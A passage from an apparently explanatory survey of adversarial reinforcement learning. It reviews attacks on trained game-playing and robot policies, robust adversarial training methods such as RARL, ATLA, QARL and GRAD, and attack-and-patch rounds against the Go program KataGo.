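The imitator doubled the win rate in Sumo Humans but made no real difference in You Shall Not Pass, where the adversary hardly needs to react to the victim. In Sumo Ants, all three attacks won less often than a normal opponent, although the two newer ones won or drew about 80% of the time. The low win rates in the Sumo games are also partly due to the scoring, which gave a draw when the victim fell without being touched, whereas Gleave and colleagues had counted such a fall as a loss.

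An attacker with access to the victim's network can see its outputs and internal activations as well as its play. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested such attackers in simulated football, where each policy controls a team of 11 players. They trained 20 victims and attacked each with four kinds of adversary. The first saw only the game. The second also saw the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of its future reward, the third instead saw the activations of its last internal layer, and the fourth saw all of these.

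All three kinds of inside information helped. The two adversaries that saw the activations did as well after 5 million training steps as the black-box adversary after 50 million, and they ended up stronger. The victim's reward estimate is useful because, in a nearly zero-sum game, it is roughly the negative of the estimate the adversary is trying to learn. Casper and colleagues argue that access to inside information mainly benefits defenders, because a program's developers can always read its network and most attackers can't.

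However, the adversary received this information before choosing its own action, even though both players are supposed to move simultaneously. The last part of the victims' training penalized randomness, so their action probabilities would often have revealed their next move. A guard who knows which way the runner is about to go can stop even a perfect runner. Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from moving second rather than from a weakness in the victim's policy under the normal rules.

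### Attacks that look like normal play

An opponent who collapses at the start of every match is easy to spot. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, considered an attacker who has only partial control of the opponent, for example after hijacking another company's robot. At each step, the opponent follows the attacker's policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ with probability $\epsilon$ and its normal policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$ otherwise:

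$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)=(1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)+\epsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)$$

Setting $\epsilon=1$ gives the original attack, and $\epsilon=0$ gives no attack. Values in between limit the opponent's behavior, as a perturbation set would. The model therefore connects the limited disturbances of single-agent robustness with the unlimited opponent of a Markov game.

Liu and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, partial control can change the victim's expected total reward by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Like the similar bound for false observations, this one is usually too loose to be useful. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total reward cannot exceed 100, but the bound already reaches 100 at $\epsilon=0.005$.

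In experiments with a simulated sumo game, an adversary with partial control of the opponent ($\epsilon=0.2$) produced game states much closer to those of normal play than an adversary with full control that won equally often. An attack can therefore succeed without the bizarre behavior that made the first adversarial policies famous, and a monitor that looks only for strange postures could miss it.

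The attacker doesn't have to be the victim's direct opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks that work through a neutral third party in a multi-agent environment. It also criticizes an earlier attack on cooperative teams, in which a minority of hostile agents influenced the rest. If a team fails after a member turns hostile, the cause may be the hostile behavior or simply the loss of a teammate. Separating the two would require a control like the motionless robot in the original experiments.

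Another approach keeps the players the same and searches for situations in which the victim plays badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that tests a trained football program this way. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position, repeatedly alters starting situations in each cell, and keeps those in which the program does worst compared with a reference policy. Some of the mistakes it found involved the offside rule. The method maps weaknesses across the pitch but does not show whether an opponent could bring about those situations in a real match.

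### Physical robots and driving

Recent experiments on physical robots show that learned policies can be fragile outside simulation, but the attacks in two papers from 2026 do not involve an opponent who acts in the same world. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) tested attacks on the camera images used by surgical robots. Across 620 physical trials of two surgical subtasks, the attacks lowered the success rate by an average of 61%. Some only disrupted the robot, while others were meant to steer it. One type used changes that looked like natural variations in the image. The attacker has to control the camera's input, so these attacks belong with the false observations in the previous section.

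*Beyond the Patch* (2026) comes closer to the threat described here. Its attacker designs a surface pattern in simulation and puts it on a real cube or cylinder near the robot. The camera records the scene accurately, but the object still misleads the robot's policy, although somewhat less effectively than in simulation. Like an adversarial policy, the attacker changes the victim's observations by changing the world. But the object doesn't choose actions or respond to the robot, so the experiment tests only part of what a second agent could do.

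Behzadan and Munir had already tested self-driving cars against an adversarial car in a 2019 paper, but Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games instead. Driving is largely cooperative, and even an optimal driver may be exploitable by someone willing to cause a crash. A collision in such a test could mean that the victim made an avoidable mistake or that no policy could have prevented the crash. To blame the victim's policy, researchers would need to show that a better response was available, as the blinded runner's success did in You Shall Not Pass.

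## Adding an adversary to a single-agent training task

A robot trained to walk in a simulator may fall over when the real floor is more slippery or its real body is heavier. One way to prepare its policy is to train it against an opponent, a second policy that pushes the simulated robot and earns reward when the robot does badly. This turns the single-agent walking task into a zero-sum Markov game. The designer discards the opponent when training ends.

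Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) developed this approach for neural network policies in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They call their method RARL, the robot's policy the protagonist, and its opponent the adversary. The underlying idea is older. Control engineers had long designed controllers by treating nature as a hostile player, and Morimoto and Doya brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2005.

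### Modelling errors as forces

Pinto and colleagues considered it impossible to list every property that might differ between the simulator and the real world, so a designer could not train on many values of every one. But they noted that many simulator errors have the same effect as an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot moves as if something were pushing its feet backwards.

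An error in mass works the same way. Suppose the simulator gives a body the mass $m$, but its real mass is $m+\Delta$. A motor that pushes with force $u$ produces a real acceleration $a$ such that

$$(m+\Delta)\,a=u,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\,a=u-\Delta a$$

The simulated body therefore moves like the real one if an extra force of $-\Delta a$ acts on it. For example, suppose the real body weighs 5 kg but the simulated one weighs 4 kg. If the motor pushes with 10 newtons, the real body accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. A backward push of 2 newtons gives the simulated body the same acceleration. An adversary that can push with up to 2 newtons can therefore imitate the error in mass, or find a force that is worse for the agent.

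The adversary can only push where the designer allows. In the experiments, it pushed on the foot of the one-legged Hopper, both feet of the two-legged Walker2d, and the torso and feet of HalfCheetah. A force on a foot cannot exactly reproduce the effect of a heavier torso, so robustness to the adversary doesn't guarantee robustness to a change in mass, which has to be tested separately.

### Taking turns

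Both players see the true state and act at the same moment. If $\mu$ is the protagonist's policy and $\nu$ the adversary's, the goal is

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

where $a^1_t$ is the protagonist's action and $a^2_t$ is the adversary's force. Solving this exactly is out of reach for a simulated robot, so RARL alternates between two phases. It first freezes the adversary and gives the protagonist a set number of updates with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. It then freezes the protagonist and updates the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Within each phase the learner faces an ordinary MDP, so any standard algorithm will do.

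The designer also sets the maximum force the adversary can apply. A maximum of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, while a very large one lets the adversary prevent the protagonist from ever succeeding. Pinto and colleagues relate this maximum to percentiles of performance. A stronger adversary makes the protagonist train on a smaller and worse share of the situations it might meet. They give no formula for converting newtons into a percentile.

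### Tests under changed mass and friction

For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone, starting from different random networks. Adding the adversary did little harm to performance without disturbances and sometimes improved it. The table gives the reward of the best policy from each method under those conditions.

| Task | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|
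| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |

They then changed the mass of the robots' torsos and the friction of the floor without further training. They published these results only as graphs, which show that RARL policies kept more of their reward than policies trained with TRPO alone for most combinations of mass and friction. The TRPO policies lost a lot of reward when the friction differed from its training value.

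The adversary's behavior suggests why this worked. When Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward, which reduced the foot's grip. It had learned to imitate a slippery floor without being given any information about friction.

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, later tested RARL on a wider set of 15 simulated tasks, changing conditions such as mass and friction. RARL still scored higher than SAC, a standard algorithm that they trained without an adversary, but the average gain was a modest 10.1%.

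### Training against false observations

RARL's adversary changes what happens to the robot. Zhang and colleagues' method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), uses the same kind of training with an adversary that changes what the robot observes.

Earlier researchers had trained agents on false observations with little success. Most used the gradients of the agent's own value estimates to work out which observation would do the most harm. Such attacks are fairly weak, so an agent can learn to withstand them and still fail against a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with one of these methods, developed by Pattanaik and colleagues, and tested them against six kinds of attack. Under the strongest attack, these agents earned a reward of 291 in Hopper, compared with 636 for agents with no robustness training. In Walker2d, the rewards were 733 and 1,086.

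ATLA replaces the gradient calculation with the kind of learned adversary that made HalfCheetah run backwards. The agent and the adversary take turns, each making one PPO update. The agent's value estimates also have to use the false observations, because Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they trained the agent on the true states.

Memory can also help against false observations, as it did in the gridworld. In the Ant task, an attacker can alter a four-legged robot's 111 inputs. The results separate the contributions of memory, the adversary, and Zhang and colleagues' earlier penalty for changes in the policy.

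| Training method in Ant | Reward without attack | Reward under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,687 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 5,696 | −513 |
| ATLA without memory | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| Penalty, without adversary or memory | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 |

As in HalfCheetah, memory helped more when the agent had an adversary to practise against. But the penalty alone helped more than ATLA and memory together, probably because small changes to so many inputs can easily alter the network's output. Combining all three worked best in all four tasks. In HalfCheetah, the penalty alone cut the undisturbed reward from 7,117 to 3,632, while the combination reduced it only to 6,157.

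These tests are unusually demanding. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and reported results for the one with median robustness. The six attacks included newly trained adversaries, and the reported reward is the agent's lowest against any of several hundred attackers.

### Two learners chasing each other

Alternating training can go round in circles, as the runner and the guard did when each kept switching to a best response. Taking smaller steps does not prevent this, as a game with one number per player shows. The protagonist picks $x$ to raise the product $xy$, and the adversary picks $y$ to lower it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. Suppose that they start at $x=1$ and $y=0$ and take turns moving a small step along their own gradients:

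$$x\leftarrow x+0.1\,y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-0.1\,x$$

The adversary makes $y$ negative, so the protagonist lowers $x$ until it is negative too. The adversary then raises $y$, and so on. The pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds without getting closer. If both players update simultaneously, they spiral outwards, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 37% per circuit.

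Reddi and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar that RARL can be unstable even in linear-quadratic problems. In such a problem, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the players' actions, and the cost depends on the squares of the state and actions. Engineers have known how to solve these problems for decades, so neural networks or complicated physics can't explain the instability.

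How much instability the adversary adds in practice is less clear. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested each policy every five rounds of training and calculated the average percentage drop in its score from one test to the next. In Cheetah-Run, the average drop was 6.9% for RARL and 4.5% for SAC without an adversary. But in Hopper-Hop it was 30% for RARL and 33% for SAC, and in a difficult pole-balancing task both figures exceeded 55%. Some of these tasks are hard to learn reliably with or without an adversary.

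One remedy is to let the protagonist anticipate the adversary's response. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, treat the protagonist as a leader who commits to a policy and the adversary as a follower who responds. This matches how people use the policy, since the designer fixes it before the world gets a chance to disturb it. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the protagonist's network and $\psi^*(\theta)$ for those of the adversary that responds to it, the leader follows the gradient

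$$\frac{df}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi}$$

where $f$ is the protagonist's expected reward. Ordinary alternating training uses only the first term, which treats the adversary as fixed. The second term estimates how the adversary will change when the protagonist does.

In a zero-sum game, the second term vanishes once the adversary has found a smooth best response, because no small change to $\psi$ can then lower $f$. The correction therefore matters while the adversary is still adapting, or if the adversary has a goal other than minimising the protagonist's reward. Huang and colleagues also change the adversary's goal, so they ran a separate comparison to isolate the effect of the learning rule. With the same goals under both rules, the leader's gradient gave steadier training than plain alternation, and results varied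 less between runs. But it requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of weights, so a network with 5,000 weights has 25 million.

### When the adversary makes the task impossible

A strong adversary can prevent the protagonist from learning its task. Huang and colleagues trained a protagonist to merge a simulated car onto a highway while an adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. After about 20 rounds, the adversary had learned to block the lane before the protagonist could enter it. The protagonist never learned to merge and drove into the end of the ramp.

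*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) introduces a small example called Lava World, in which an agent on a platform has to find a hidden goal within 20 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping into the surrounding lava gives −15 and ends the game. The adversary chooses the location of the goal and can put it in the lava. Searching the platform for all 20 steps then gives a total of −20, so the agent learns to jump into the lava immediately. This is a correct response to the adversary, but the resulting policy is useless to anyone who expects the goal to be reachable.

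They solve this by penalising the adversary for impossible conditions. They call a condition feasible if some policy could earn at least $\lambda$ under it, a threshold the designer chooses. In Lava World, $\lambda$ is −10, which rules out goals in the lava. To test whether a proposed condition is feasible, they train a separate agent on that condition alone. If this agent earns less than $\lambda$, the adversary receives a large penalty, so it learns to choose conditions that are hard but possible.

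Lanier and colleagues tested the resulting policy on every reachable goal, which is a more thorough test than training a new adversary. The policy's worst result was better than those of policies that had trained against an unrestricted adversary or on random goals. Most of the possible goals were in the lava, so the policy trained on random goals had also learned to jump into it.

The method also worked with simulated robots, but finding out which disturbances were feasible for the tests required training seven agents on each of 121 settings, or 847 agents per robot. The designer still has to choose a limit, although it may be easier to say how well a robot should be able to perform than to specify every force it might meet.

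Huang and colleagues' adversary instead maximises a mixture of two quantities:

$$\alpha\,(-R)+(1-\alpha)\,V^*$$

Here $R$ is the protagonist's expected reward and $V^*$ is the best reward any policy could earn under the conditions the adversary creates, which Huang and colleagues estimate by training another agent. Blocking the lane lowers both $R$ and $V^*$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the adversary gains only from conditions in which the protagonist could have done better. The protagonist then learned to pass through the middle lane and move immediately to the far lane, out of the other car's way. Huang and colleagues tested it over a range of fixed levels of aggressiveness, but not against a newly trained adversary.

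### Adversaries that start out foolish

Reddi and colleagues do not restrict what the adversary may do, but they make it choose badly at first. In their method, QARL, the adversary picks action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-J(s,a)/\alpha\right)$$

where $J(s,a)$ is the protagonist's expected reward if the adversary takes that action. The temperature $\alpha$ (unrelated to the weight $\alpha$ above) controls how carefully the adversary chooses. At a very high temperature it acts at random, and as the temperature approaches zero it always takes the most harmful action.

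The guard from the first section illustrates this. A runner who always goes left earns 0 if the guard covers left and 1 if the guard covers right. Against this runner, a guard with a very high temperature covers left about half the time. The guard covers left 73% of the time at $\alpha=1$ and 98% of the time at $\alpha=0.25$. If the guard's temperature falls gradually during training, the runner first learns to run and then learns to be unpredictable.

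QARL lowers the temperature only while the protagonist's average reward stays above a chosen threshold. By the end of training, the adversary is nearly perfectly rational, so the protagonist still faces the full minimax problem. Reddi and colleagues compared the method with RARL and three variants on 15 tasks, with ten runs of each. The table gives the average change relative to SAC.

| Method | Performance | Performance under changed mass, friction and so on |
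|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with random noise in the updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Adversary's force grows on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Adversary's force grows as the protagonist improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The first column appears to show reward against an adversary that the researchers trained on each frozen protagonist, although they also describe the losses as losses of ordinary performance. Either way, adversarial training often reduced the protagonist's reward, and QARL avoided this. The most informative comparison is between QARL and the method that gradually increases the adversary's force. Both start with an easy opponent and make it harder as the protagonist improves, but only QARL improved robustness. Protagonists may learn more from a clumsy adversary at full strength than from a skilful one that can barely push, perhaps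 because the clumsy one's random pushes cover a wider range of situations.

### Several adversaries, and disturbances linked over time

A protagonist that has trained against only the latest adversary may no longer handle earlier ones well. In the $xy$ game, the players never reach the equilibrium, but their average position over a full circuit is close to it. This suggests keeping old policies and training against a mixture of them. In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues proposed training against a population of adversaries.

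*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents GRAD, a method that keeps a population of protagonists and a population of adversaries. GRAD plays every protagonist against every adversary and records the results in a payoff table. It solves this table as a matrix game to get an equilibrium mixture for each side. It then trains a new protagonist against the mixture of adversaries and a new adversary against the mixture of protagonists, adds both to the populations, and repeats. GRAD is a version of policy-space response oracles, a general method for large games.

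Liang and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length and the number of actions is finite, but in the worst case it has to add every deterministic policy first. The proof also does not cover their robots, which have continuous actions.

They designed GRAD for disturbances that change gradually. The usual perturbation set lets an adversary blow the wind hard from the left at one step and hard from the right at the next. Liang and colleagues therefore limit both the size of each perturbation $p_t$ and how much it may change between steps:

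$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\epsilon,\qquad \lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\epsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to a fifth of $\epsilon$, so the adversary needs ten steps to go from a full push in one direction to a full push in the other. The second limit has no effect if $\bar\epsilon$ is at least $2\epsilon$. Since the adversary's options now depend on its previous perturbation, that perturbation becomes part of the game's state, and the protagonist may not be able to observe it.

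When Liang and colleagues loosened the limit on change, their trained attacker did less damage to an existing robust policy. A perfect attacker would have done at least as much damage as before, because the looser limit still allowed every attack that the tighter one did. The trained attacker must therefore have failed to find the best attack under the looser limit. Liang and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit helps an attacker by giving it fewer possibilities to search.

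The table shows rewards under a variant of the attack in which each perturbation must stay close to the average of the previous ten. PA-ATLA is a successor to ATLA that trains against a stronger adversary, and WocaR estimates the worst case without training an adversary.

| Task | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
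| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

GRAD did best in every task, beating the next best method by between 5% (HalfCheetah) and 36% (Humanoid). Liang and colleagues trained the attackers from scratch against the finished policies, which makes the test more convincing. But they trained GRAD for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the task, and the ATLA methods for only 2 or 10 million. Some of GRAD's lead over those methods may come from the extra training.

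Robustness to an adversary also carried over only partly to a change in the robot's body. When Liang and colleagues restricted the range of one of HalfCheetah's motors, GRAD's reward fell by more than three quarters, from 6,047 to 1,369. This was still slightly higher than the 1,143 achieved by the better of two methods designed for errors in the simulator's physics.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

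Recent methods mostly keep RARL's alternating structure and try to stabilise it. UACER, the 2025 method by Wu and colleagues, changes how each player estimates the value of its actions. Those estimates become unreliable when the opponent keeps changing. UACER therefore trains several value networks at once, called critics, and combines them as

$$Q=\text{mean of the critics}+\beta\times\text{their standard deviation}$$

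The weight $\beta$ starts at 1 and falls towards zero. Early in training, the players therefore favor actions the critics disagree on, which encourages exploration. Later they rely on the average of the critics' estimates.

Much of the same team developed a second method, RACER. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that RARL's walking robot spent much of its training close to the ground and barely moving, where it could learn little about walking. They give the adversary the reward

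$$r_{\text{adversary}}=-\left(r_{\text{protagonist}}+R(s)\right)$$

where $R(s)$ grows when the robot is too low, too slow or otherwise close to failure. The adversary therefore loses reward when it keeps the robot in such a state. RACER also penalises large disagreements between the critics. The game is no longer zero-sum, and the adversary now has a reason to avoid the situations a designer may fear most. The robot may get less practice at recovering from a near fall, so it needs to be tested against an adversary without this restraint.

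Both methods build on QARL, and both papers include results on the same two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. The researchers froze each finished protagonist and trained an adversary to push it as harmfully as possible. The table shows the protagonist's reward, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 |
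| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER (2025) | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 |
| RACER (2026) | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 |

RACER's comparison omits UACER, which scored higher than RACER in Walker-Run and about the same in Cheetah-Run. The scores for RARL and QARL are identical in the two papers, but the 2025 paper describes the margins as standard errors and the 2026 paper as standard deviations. For five runs, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so at least one description is wrong. Apart from UACER's result in Walker-Run, the differences in score are small compared with the margins.

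It is also unclear whether the test adversaries were trained from scratch. Both papers say the researchers "continue" to train or optimise an adversary after freezing the protagonist, which could mean they started with the protagonist's old training partner. A new adversary, or better still several, might find weaknesses that the old one never learned to exploit.

RACER's lead over SAC in Walker-Run must come at least partly from learning to run better in general, and that part may have little to do with robustness. Even with no adversary, SAC scored 261, less than RACER scored under attack.

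Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, discourage excessive force through the adversary's objective. Their adversary tries to maximise the ratio

$$\frac{\text{accumulated cost to the protagonist}}{\text{accumulated squared size of the disturbance}}$$

Doubling a disturbance quadruples the denominator, so this helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. But if the task has some cost even without a disturbance, the adversary can make the ratio arbitrarily large by barely pushing. The algorithm adds a constant to the denominators in its updates, which greatly weakens the incentive to shrink a disturbance that is already small.

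Lee and Lee tested the method, called CoDRA, on two pendulum-balancing tasks with a range of forces and masses. On the harder task, a double pendulum, it had the lowest cost at every level of force, including one beyond its training range. It also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of masses, although it had never trained on changes in mass. Its advantage was smaller with a single pendulum. Tests under preset conditions measure how well a controller performs under ordinary variation, but an adversary trained against the finished controller would be a harder test.

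## Training against opponents in competitive games

The adversaries in the previous section exist only during training, and the designer decides how strong they can be. A competitive game already has a second player, and the rules determine what that player can do. But the designer still has to find training opponents that are good enough to teach the policy something and varied enough to expose its mistakes. Finding varied opponents has proved much harder than finding good ones.

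### Self-play

The standard solution is self-play, in which a policy trains against present or past copies of itself. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. Both players start with the same random network. One learns by playing against the other, which stays frozen. The designer then copies the improved network to the frozen player and repeats the process. The learner always faces an opponent of about its own strength, so it wins often enough to learn from its results. KataGo became superhuman at Go through self-play.

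Many versions of self-play train the policy against randomly chosen older copies of itself so that it does not forget how to beat them. Bansal and colleagues did this with simulated robots.

Training typically ends when each player wins about half of its games, but an even win rate is weak evidence that the policies are good. In a symmetric game, any policy, even one that moves at random, wins half of its decisive games against an exact copy of itself.

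### What averaging guarantees

If each player learns only to beat the other's latest policy, the two can cycle through the same policies, as the runner and the guard did. Fictitious play, an older method from game theory, avoids this by having each player respond to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in any finite two-player zero-sum matrix game, both players' averages converge to an equilibrium.

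Suppose the runner and the guard from the first section follow this rule. Both start on the left, and each repeats its last choice when two choices look equally good.

| Rounds played | Runner has gone left | Guard has covered left | Exploitability of runner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 37% | 75% | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 33.5% | 70.4% | 0.001 |
| Equilibrium | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0 |

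The runner's average policy approaches the equilibrium, but its latest policy never does, because the runner commits to one side in each round. The latest policy's exploitability is therefore 1/3 in round 1,000, the same as in round 1.

The theorem therefore helps only a designer who deploys the average. With neural networks, deploying the average means keeping the old policies and picking one at random before each game, or training another network to imitate the mixture. Averaging the networks' weights does not average their behavior. Guo and colleagues report that fictitious play failed to converge in a simple coin-matching game, but they looked at its final policies, which the theorem does not cover.

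In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) cite a 2015 result by Heinrich and colleagues that extends the guarantee to reinforcement learning if each learner eventually finds a best response. They note that this condition can fail. For example, the learner may get stuck on a policy that no small change improves, or its network may be unable to represent the best response.

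### Why weaknesses survive

Two copies of the same policy tend to play the same kind of game, so rings like those in the cyclic attack rarely came up in KataGo's self-play. A policy's minimax guarantee depends on its play in every situation an opponent could create, but self-play corrects mistakes only in situations the copies reach.

Self-play can also settle into a local equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its policy slightly, although a large change might help. Gleave and colleagues argue that a local equilibrium doesn't protect a policy from an adversary that starts from a random network, because it probably starts far from the policies the victim has learned to handle. Their adversary beat one of the robots nearly twice as often as that robot's regular opponent did. The regular opponent therefore can't have been a best response, so the two were not in a true equilibrium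 even after hundreds of millions of steps of training.

### Fine-tuning against one adversary

The obvious remedy for a known adversary is to train the victim against it. Gleave and colleagues tried this on the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the game in which the adversary wins by lying on the ground. Training against only the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to get past a normal blocker.

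Gleave and colleagues then trained another copy of the runner against either the normal blocker or the adversary, chosen at random for each game. This runner resisted the adversary about as well and kept most of its skill against the normal blocker, which won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% before. They suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that are useful against normal opponents but easy to manipulate.

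New adversaries, trained against each of the two retrained runners with the original method, won at least as often as the first adversary had. They also beat the original runner. They won by lying in the runner's path and tripping it, whereas the first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it. The retraining seems to have removed the runners' confusion at an opponent's odd posture but left them vulnerable to being tripped.

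A defended policy must be tested against an attacker trained to beat the defended version. In 2021, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned victims against strong adversaries and found that the victims also resisted weaker ones. Czempin and Gleave note that the test used adversaries trained against the original victims, so it does not show whether the fine-tuned victims would resist a new attacker trained against them.

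### Patching KataGo

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go AIs. New attackers beat all three, even though Go looks like a favorable place to find a lasting defence. KataGo is far stronger than any human, its opponent can only make legal moves, and the game is zero-sum, so good play and robust play don't conflict in principle. People can also learn with little effort to answer the cyclic attack, which captures a ring of KataGo's stones.

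They use three standards of robustness. A policy meets the first if an ordinarily skilled human could not take over at any point in a game and consistently do much better on purpose. The second is the amount of computation needed to train a successful attacker. For an attacker that wins half its games, this can never exceed the computation needed to train the victim, since a second copy of the victim would also win half. The third is how quickly the victim overcomes an attack as it searches more before each move.

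The first defence came from KataGo's developer, David Wu, who since December 2022 has started a small share of its self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. This cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%, but when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the defended network, its win rate rose to 92%. The further training took 8% as much computation as the defence.

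Those are their headline figures. Their detailed results vary with the attack and with KataGo's search budget.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

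In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones where it would then have to recapture one. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

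Wu added positions from the gift attack and the first of the two cyclic attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 test games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary with the larger ring, starting from an earlier adversary. The additional training took 293 days on a single graphics processor, about 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo's network.

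The second cyclic attack was better than the first, so the table does not necessarily show that KataGo became weaker between the two dates. Against the December network at 65,536 visits, the second attack won 35% of games, compared with 27% for the first. The patches did make KataGo harder to attack, since the original attack had won 97% of games against an unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The rings in the first new attack nearly always enclosed the same shape, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had narrowed the range of attacks that worked.

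### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence repeats the patching automatically. Tseng and colleagues started with the unpatched KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. To preserve KataGo's general strength, they used self-play for 82% of its training games and the adversary for the other 18%.

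KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games when it had 256 visits per move. It kept beating all the earlier ones, since its training data still included their games. But almost every new adversary found another way to win, always with a ring, by varying its size, its position and the stones inside it. A human who can answer one version can answer them all, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring in time, but KataGo's network did not generalise between them in the same way.

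After the ninth round, Tseng and colleagues tested the final network against the last adversary in the series and two others that had never played the intermediate networks.

| Attacker | Training cost, as a share of the victim's | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| First separate attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
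| Second separate attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The first separate attacker started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, and it discovered its own ring attack. The attacker threatens to split KataGo's ring at a point where the stones appear safely connected. KataGo protects the connection when it should be capturing stones, and loses the entire ring on the next move.

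The defence helped most at high search budgets. At 4,096 visits, the two separate attackers won only 4% and 5% of games. The ninth adversary's results show that the network still had a weakness at that level and well above it, but the separate attackers may not have found it. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search, so a plateau doesn't show that an attack has reached its limit.

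Failed attacks in the series made some networks look more robust than they were. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against the networks they trained on, but the ninth adversary later beat all three networks.

The nine rounds of defence against known attacks took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as many. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is producing enough different attacks to train on, and suggest looking for faster ways to generate them. The defence also weakened ordinary play. With equal search, the final network lost 66% of games against the unpatched KataGo it had started from.

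### Changing the network

The third defence used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, to test an explanation for the weakness. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. A vision transformer might not have this problem, because it can compare distant parts of the board directly.

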